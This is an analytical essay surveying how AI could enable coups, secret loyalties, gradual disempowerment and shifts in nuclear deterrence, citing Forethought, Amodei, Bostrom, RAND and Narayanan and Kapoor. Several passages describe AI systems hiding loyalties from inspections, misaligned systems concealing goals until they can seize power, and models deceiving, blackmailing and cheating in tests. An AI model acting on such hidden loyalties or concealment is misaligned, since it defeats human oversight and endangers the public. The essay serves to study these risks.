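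Another path depends on secret loyalty, a disposition hidden in an AI system to serve one person or group. In this scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems. He tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on when it designs its successor. Years later, the armed forces adopt military systems descended from these. The systems pass military tests, behave normally, and seize power when he orders them to. No human employee has to take part in the plot, so nobody can expose it.

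There is limited evidence for this path. Researchers have trained experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they can act on it, and Forethought cites them as a proof of concept. They show that a model can conceal something from ordinary tests. It would be much harder to create a loyalty that survives several redesigns and then an army's own inspections. Forethought replies that the leading company might be so far ahead that nobody outside it would know how to inspect its systems.

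The last path is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which could let a few people take control even if no AI system were disloyal. In the report's example, a government combines AI development into one project for reasons of national security, and the president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves. Meanwhile, the army is replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks many military systems at once, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. Hacking so many systems at once might work if a single AI project had designed most of them, because they could then share the same flaws. Someone with exclusive access might instead build weapons secretly in factories that have no human workers to notice.

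*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the same thing might begin inside a company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next system before anyone outside the company has seen it, and use it for their own ends. By then the company may have intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that only states used to have, without the checks that democratic states put on them. An insider or an outsider who stole the system could try the same.

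These three paths can also reinforce one another. A president with the best AI advisers could ask them how to get loyal robots past a sceptical parliament, and a chief executive with the best AI researchers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. This makes the combined risk higher than it would be if the three were independent. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with Davidson, gives an estimated likelihood of 10% over the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if spread evenly. The estimate is a judgement about systems that do not exist yet, and there is no record of comparable events to check it against.

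### Amodei's tools and the actors he fears

Amodei covers much of the same ground but starts from the tools that a ruler would use. He lists four:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by a powerful AI, could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around.
- **Surveillance.** An AI able to break into most computer systems could read the world's messages, make sense of them, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
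- **Propaganda.** A personal AI agent that knows someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than today's social media can.
- **Strategic advice.** A "virtual Bismarck" could guide a ruler's diplomacy, military planning and economic policy, and make the other three tools work better.

Drones replace soldiers, and surveillance replaces informers and secret police. Propaganda instead leaves people in their jobs and makes them less inclined to refuse. Amodei's claims about propaganda also go further beyond the evidence than his claims about the other tools. He thinks that much stronger models could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. Davidson cites an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As he remembers it, the AI's comments were among the most persuasive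 few per cent. The study broke the forum's rules, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, understood that the researchers would not publish it. Even if the result holds, persuading people who have invited argument is very different from making a population accept tyranny. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged that AI-written text was by then roughly as persuasive as human writing, but that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on elections.

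AI may become good at strategic advice later than it gains the other abilities. Davidson points out that a computer can check a model's code or mathematics automatically, whereas the result of a political manoeuvre may take years to appear and is hard to score.

Amodei also ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. He wants them to have strong AI for their own defence, but so few people are needed to operate it that a government could bypass the safeguards that stop it from using its army and intelligence services against its own people. He ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third, because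 they don't make frontier models but could seize the machines that run them.

AI companies come last on his list, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. They have the data centres, the models, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Forethought is more worried about AI companies than he is, and regards their leaders as the greatest danger when it comes to secret loyalties. Some of the ways a company might gain power are also legal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, file patents on a huge scale, and use its influence to shape regulation.

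Davidson agrees with Amodei about where control by one leader is most likely. In China and Russia, he says, the executive has already taken at least half the steps towards such control, and AI might just entrench the existing system.

### What could stop a coup

Forethought concedes that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI capabilities, but doubts that access will stay so even. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic. In that case, a company four months ahead would have a lead as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Whether control of AI is concentrating is disputed.

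A better answer is that some of these coups don't depend on having superior AI. If the government owns the robots and chooses their software, the opposition can't install its own models, however good they are. Similarly, if AI takes over the work of a ministry, a rival system could offer analysis and advice but would have no authority to act. Competition between countries wouldn't necessarily help their citizens either. Amodei imagines several great powers, each with its own powerful AI and none able to defeat the others, all repressing their own people as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Rival AI therefore protects fairly well against a single ruler of the world, but much less well against tyranny within a country.

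The law is another possible barrier. American soldiers have a duty to the constitution, and Davidson thinks the constitution as a whole is designed to keep a president from having an army with no limits on its use. But it doesn't mention robots, and he isn't confident that its specific wording would make an obedient robot army illegal. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. If AI systems still worked this way after those operators were gone, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

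The report recommends training military AI to refuse such orders itself, but warns that commanders may not trust a machine to make legal judgements during a war, and that a leader with good AI advisers might find a loophole that the machine would accept but a human officer would not. Still, a robot that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger check than a human soldier, because its refusal would not depend on which side seemed likely to win. The plotters in Singh's account could not gain its support by capturing the radio station. Whether automation weakens the check on rulers therefore depends largely on who writes the machines' instructions and whether anyone else can read them.

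People inside the institutions are probably the most important obstacle in the early stages, since a leader has to introduce the loyal machines while the people they will replace can still object. In Forethought's scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits, officials resign and the press protests, but they lose because management wants higher productivity or a popular president pushes on regardless. Such objections could fail, particularly in a crisis, but each scenario assumes that they do.

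Davidson admits that a company would have a harder time seizing control than a president, because it would have to keep its plan secret for years, while a president can act openly and claim to be acting lawfully. Today's models are too erratic to hide a loyalty reliably. Someone might also keep an old copy of the model and examine it years later with better methods, or find the records of its training. A real automated army would also be messier than the stories suggest. Hundreds of different AI systems would run hundreds of kinds of equipment, and contractors and security staff would already be watching for foreign sabotage. Davidson thinks controlling all of it might be too difficult even for a very capable AI.

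Advanced AI would remove an old safeguard against companies seizing power. Davidson suggests that arms manufacturers don't stage coups because soldiers have to operate the weapons and because an army buys from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers to operate them, and having several suppliers would offer little protection if one company's AI designed most of the equipment.

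Filan argues that a company might also hold back because anyone who builds a hidden loyalty into an AI has shown that AI can hide its loyalties, and should wonder whether the system is hiding loyalties of its own. Heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, and even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to an AI might deter them. Davidson replies that a company might have private tests that the system had never learned to pass, and that a company already selling its AI everywhere would have accepted most of that risk. He agrees that a plotter would have to deploy the system in the army faster than rivals did, and that a real fear of losing control of it would discourage this.

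Hardware is another possible obstacle. Amodei noted in January 2026 that the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war were not yet fully autonomous, and Davidson calls it a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. Taking power might require a modest number of machines, or none if the leader works through elections, courts and patronage. Keeping power without anyone's consent is far more demanding. Until machines can harvest crops, repair power lines and unload ships, a general strike would still hurt a new ruler, and the military government in Ghana shows what can happen when too many people stop cooperating. The argument is therefore more convincing about how a leader might take control than about how he could soon rule without everyone else's cooperation.

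### When AI systems take power for themselves

A coup leader who hands an army to AI systems has to trust that they are obedient. The systems might instead be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and might hide this until they are in a position to act. In that case, Forethought says, the coup could succeed for a while, until the systems removed the leader as well. Better methods for making AI do what people want would make a takeover by AI less likely, but they would also give a would-be dictator a more dependable army, which complicates the common hope that research on such methods will reduce both dangers. Davidson responds that a leader could attempt a coup before the problem is solved, because they only have to believe that it has been.

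The usual argument that AI could take control is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many different tasks may learn to seek power and keep doing so in the real world. Amodei thinks people who call this outcome inevitable have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for a proof. His company's researchers have found that models take on a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one fixed goal.

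He accepts a more moderate version. Models are unpredictable, and in tests they have deceived, blackmailed and cheated. As they become more capable, some of their odd behaviour may be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral idea to a monstrous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. This version requires fewer assumptions than the power-seeking argument, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely these outcomes are.

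A misaligned system would face some of the same obstacles as a human plotter, since it would also need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Amodei argues that it could take over existing robots or design new ones, and that people already do plenty of work for clients and employers they have never met. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly describes a scenario in which an AI organises something like the Chilean coup from a distance, with few signs beforehand. Either way, a society whose army and ministries were already run by machines would be much easier to take over than one that still employed people in them.

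### Losing control when nobody seizes it

People could also lose power to AI without a coup or a rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that people influence economies, cultures and states explicitly, through things like voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need people to function and so have to serve them to some extent. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against anyone.

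A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whoever is in office. If most of the money came instead from a few companies staffed by AI, that reason would weaken, even though the constitution and elections might not change. This could happen without anyone deciding to harm the public. Firms would replace workers because their competitors did, and officials would listen more to the companies that paid most of the taxes.

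The changes could also reinforce one another. In *Position*, a later version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that economic power shapes culture and politics, and that cultural change alters how people vote and spend. They think this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* notes that the idea has a forerunner in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, in which humanity goes out "with a whimper".

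Voters might not put up with this. Many retired people do no paid work, yet governments often treat them well, which suggests that institutions don't serve people only because they need their labour. Pensioners do have working relatives, though, and most workers expect to grow old. Bales gives several reasons why people might fail to step in. The rich and powerful may benefit from the new arrangements. A group that gives up AI on its own will lose out to groups that keep it. People may have lost the skills to run things themselves, and may not be able to tell where the trouble comes from when machines make decisions so quickly. These are good reasons to expect a reversal to be difficult, but they don't show that it would be impossible.

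*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines could do only part of the work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument that AI could enable coups also depends on continued progress, but a coup could happen during a short period when one group was ahead, whereas gradual disempowerment requires AI to keep displacing people for a long time.

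Bales gives a broader account, in which many smaller harms combine. His polycrisis model starts from a world where no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI systems don't have insatiable goals. AI still causes cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and a concentration of wealth. These harms interact, mostly by making society worse at dealing with problems. Inequality causes unrest, constant emergencies exhaust institutions (as Covid exhausted British hospitals), the rich are protected and so have less reason to act, and people can no longer agree on what is true.

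From there, Bales sees three ways to an existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a slow loss of control to competing AI systems, or a takeover by AI. He thinks an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis than in a healthy one, because AI systems would already hold more power and people would be less able to organise against them. An AI could then succeed with less ability, and less tendency to seek power, than the usual argument requires.

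Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to be worth studying, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyberdefence. His model also has some internal tension, since most of the harms he describes weaken governments, while a lasting dictatorship needs a strong one. He suggests that state weakness and dictatorship could arise in different countries, or one after the other, with a weakened state falling to a coup whose leaders then use AI to rebuild its strength.

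## The view that AI upsets the balance between states

Terrorists and would-be dictators don't yet have the power they want, but nuclear-armed governments can already devastate civilisation. They hold back largely because they expect retaliation. Some researchers worry that AI could weaken that expectation, and that a government with ordinary motives might then decide that attacking first was safer.

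### How a second strike keeps the peace

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the likely penalty outweigh any gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. If both sides have that ability, striking first is suicidal. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) points out that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's arsenal.

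The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained how such forces restrain even much stronger states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia over issues Russia cares deeply about, because Russia can always threaten to escalate.

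This arrangement took time to build. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers gained reasonably secure second-strike forces, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive attack in a crisis. Some early ways of securing these forces were dangerous. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a country with enough missile silos to guarantee retaliation might also have enough missiles to disarm its rival. Submarines helped most, because an attacker could not expect to find them all.

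Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, nuclear weapons easier to destroy and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and each side would have known that the other was making the same calculation. He calls this "safe first strike". It is his main example of a Type-2a vulnerability, meaning a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and, in the semi-anarchic condition, have an incentive to do so. In the easy-nukes story, the danger comes from a few people with very unusual motives among the many who have the means. A Type-2a world might have only two governments with the means, but normal leaders in their position would be tempted to use them.

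Rivalry can also give states an incentive to gamble. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Governments racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could face a similar choice if each thought the technology might escape control but expected its rival to build it anyway.

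### Finding every weapon at once

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways an attacker can defeat a second strike: destroy all the victim's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. AI might help with all three. At sea, it could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar used to look for submarine wakes. On land, satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can go through, and software could be trained to recognise missile trucks from the many photographs of them in parades. The software wouldn't need to find each truck's exact location, as long as it shrank the area the attacker had to bomb with nuclear warheads.

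The attacker has to find everything, which is difficult. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding each one and sinks any it finds.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Chance that no more than one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |

Raising the chance of destroying each submarine from 50% to 90% makes destroying them all about 350 times as likely, but the attacker would still fail roughly two times in three. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could be ruinous. The country may also have mobile launchers. If it had 100, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy them all only 37% of the time. With a 90% chance against each submarine, it would destroy every submarine and launcher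 13% of the time.

As the last column shows, missile defence that could stop everything one submarine could fire would raise an attacker's chance of success from 35% to 74% at the middle level of detection.

All these figures assume that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others, which may be wrong. A new sensor might work against every submarine or against none. In that case, an attacker with a 90% chance of finding one submarine would have close to a 90% chance of finding all ten, but also a nearly 10% chance of finding none.

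Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI did the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a country without such AI would still pay $1 million for its missile. That example assumes a hundredfold saving, whereas Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale thinks the leading country could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles could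 carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and leaders might have fewer scruples about ordering one.

The tenfold saving is the argument's weak point. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration. If AI cut both to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale argues that research, development and administration also make components expensive. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That may hold for small, specialised components, but it is weak evidence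 that a whole arsenal could be built for a tenth of the cost.

### Why hidden forces may stay hidden

Much current research on nuclear policy suggests that second-strike forces will survive. The search area for submarines is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, gave any real improvement, and that this improvement was incremental. He concluded that none of these technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to the submarines that are now hard to find. This conflicts with Pimpale's claim about satellites, though Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's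 position only temporarily and that drones would have to do the tracking.

Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better sensors and underwater drones can protect missile submarines as well as threaten them. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces could guard the surrounding water.

Mobile launchers are easier to see but still hard to hit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that an attacker who finds a launcher must still send its position to a weapon, and the launcher has moved by the time the weapon arrives. The defender can also hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the launchers faster. A country that is well behind in AI can do all of these.

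Missile defence would have under half an hour to stop possibly hundreds of warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and would have to tell them apart from cheap decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and each British missile submarine carries a letter in which the prime minister may tell its commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

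Above all, nobody can rehearse such an attack. A government could test its software on models of the enemy's networks and on old sonar recordings, but a full test on the real targets would look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the system was wrong, China could retaliate against American cities.

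The Cold War shows that a defender can fall behind for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It was never good enough for a disarming strike. Still, the argument that deterrence will survive depends on defenders noticing a new danger and having time to respond. Lalwani accepts that this argument might not hold if AI advanced very fast. But tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would take years to build and be very hard to hide, so manufacturing speed matters here at least as much as research speed.

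Governments may not feel safe even if their second-strike forces survive. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons and put them on higher alert long before a rival could disarm them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade and enlarge their forces to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

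### A growing lead and the threat of sabotage

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others, even if nobody can predict which weapon would provide it. The best-known argument for this is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They think the danger comes from handing AI research over to AI entirely, which they call an intelligence recursion. A six-month lead means little while both sides advance at the same ordinary pace. But if research then sped up tenfold, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in those six months and could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

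Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no superpower would wait for this to happen, because a rival that controlled such an AI could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Other states could secretly corrupt the project's training runs, attack its computers over a network or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Because every state expects sabotage, none makes an open bid for dominance, a stand-off the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

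The three expect something like this to arise by default, and propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell each other what would provoke sabotage, starting with a recursion, and would try mild interference before anything worse. They would build data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill few civilians. They would also let each other see enough of their projects to tell dangerous ones from ordinary ones.

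MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but in nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike a rival that has so far only done research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

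Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. They say neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that the threat could steer it towards less risky methods. Their reply makes a good case that sabotage could delay a rival, but a weaker case that threatening sabotage would deter one.

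Other critics doubt that governments could detect the projects they were supposed to deter. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals. A government might mistake a new cloud-computing network for a superintelligence project and attack it, or miss a real project. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They are right, but a policy of preparing to attack depends on good information much more than waiting does.

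In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. A third critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might be over within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. MAIM therefore works only if a recursion is fast enough to threaten an overwhelming lead but slow enough for rivals to sabotage it.

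*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a stand-off would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if AI projects could resist hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which it calls "dangerously unstable".

RAND's alternatives would make AI projects harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough for a country to ride out an attack, which would give it less reason to fear one. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

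The two plans conflict, since MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable and RAND wants to protect them. Which plan is safer depends mostly on whether one country could suddenly pull far ahead. If it could, a rival with well-protected data centres would be alarming. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, in which case there may never be a moment worth going to war over. Nuclear forces also matter, because a government that trusts its nuclear-armed submarines has less to fear from a rival's AI and less reason to bomb it.

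### Machine speed and human control

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz explains that an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and that an officer who trusted it might not overrule it as Petrov did. Hackers might also feed the system false signals, or blind it to delay a response.

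Faster conventional war could add to the pressure. Leaders who feared losing before they had time to think might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons as soon as sensors indicate an attack. Or they might authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

Horowitz also gives the opposite case. Quicker detection could give leaders more time to decide, and armed forces want equipment that works and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the matter, but predicts that countries will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, the greatest danger would come from countries with small or exposed arsenals, and a rival's search for their submarines could push them towards automation even if the rival never found one.

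Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The account of what they agreed comes mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

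China's published account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted words don't refer to military decisions. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had made a similar appeal at the White House in September, when Trump resisted curbs on AI. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

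Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but later in the interview of launching a "major military operation". Only the first phrase clearly covers a drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons.

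A promise of human involvement may not mean much if the human has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. The United States is expanding its use of such systems too, and announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Horowitz suggests a more practical agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which armed forces would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy.

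A rule that kept humans involved could reduce the risk of a false alarm starting a war, but it wouldn't stop either country from using AI to hunt for submarines or trying to reach superintelligence first. Bessent treated that race as a separate matter and said of the American lead, "We must stay ahead."

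## The view that AI shifts power slowly and that societies can adapt

In the arguments so far, terrorists, presidents and rival governments gain power because more capable AI soon changes what they can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that such changes usually take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in control. They don't think AI is overrated, an opinion that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats separately as the "mirage" view. *Converging Risks* lists the spread of capability to more actors among the main risks under the normal-technology view.

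### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, such as large language models, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly, but an application has to work in a particular setting, and adopting it means changing habits, organisations and sometimes laws. Electricity is their main precedent. It barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

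Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people overestimate the speed of AI adoption because they count users instead of measuring how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Their September 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

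Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 kinds of software that help make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

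Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because letting them learn by crashing was too dangerous.

This argument is strongest against the risk of AI-enabled coups, because slow adoption would give opponents more time to object before an army came to rely on robots. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is classified and they think it needs separate treatment. Their evidence about hospitals and offices therefore doesn't show how quickly an army would adopt AI in a crisis.

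### Why capability is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and expect the people to keep up at most tasks.

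Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they would concentrate on limiting its power. Many people who fear superintelligence try instead to give AI good aims, because they doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access it needs for its task, audit it, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of control. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

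They think businesses will want this control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence. They also see no simple reason for countries to race each other to adopt AI carelessly, since most accidents would happen at home. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants.

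An AI that took its orders too literally would probably fail on minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A deceptive system might behave well on the minor tasks and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for it. Such checks offer less protection against a would-be dictator with an obedient robot army. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, though they doubt that these are existential.

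### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, the use of licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

One reason is that a model often can't detect misuse. An attacker trying to trick a company's employee might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email, but a marketing department might make the same requests. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

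They also think restrictions would be brittle. The knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would have to keep tightening controls. Even then, a single theft or leak could defeat them. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would affect all its users, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread among its users in the 2000s.

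In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. They replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer to the fear of attacks by small groups therefore depends on the offence–defence balance and on how well societies prepare.

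Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years such tools have searched at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

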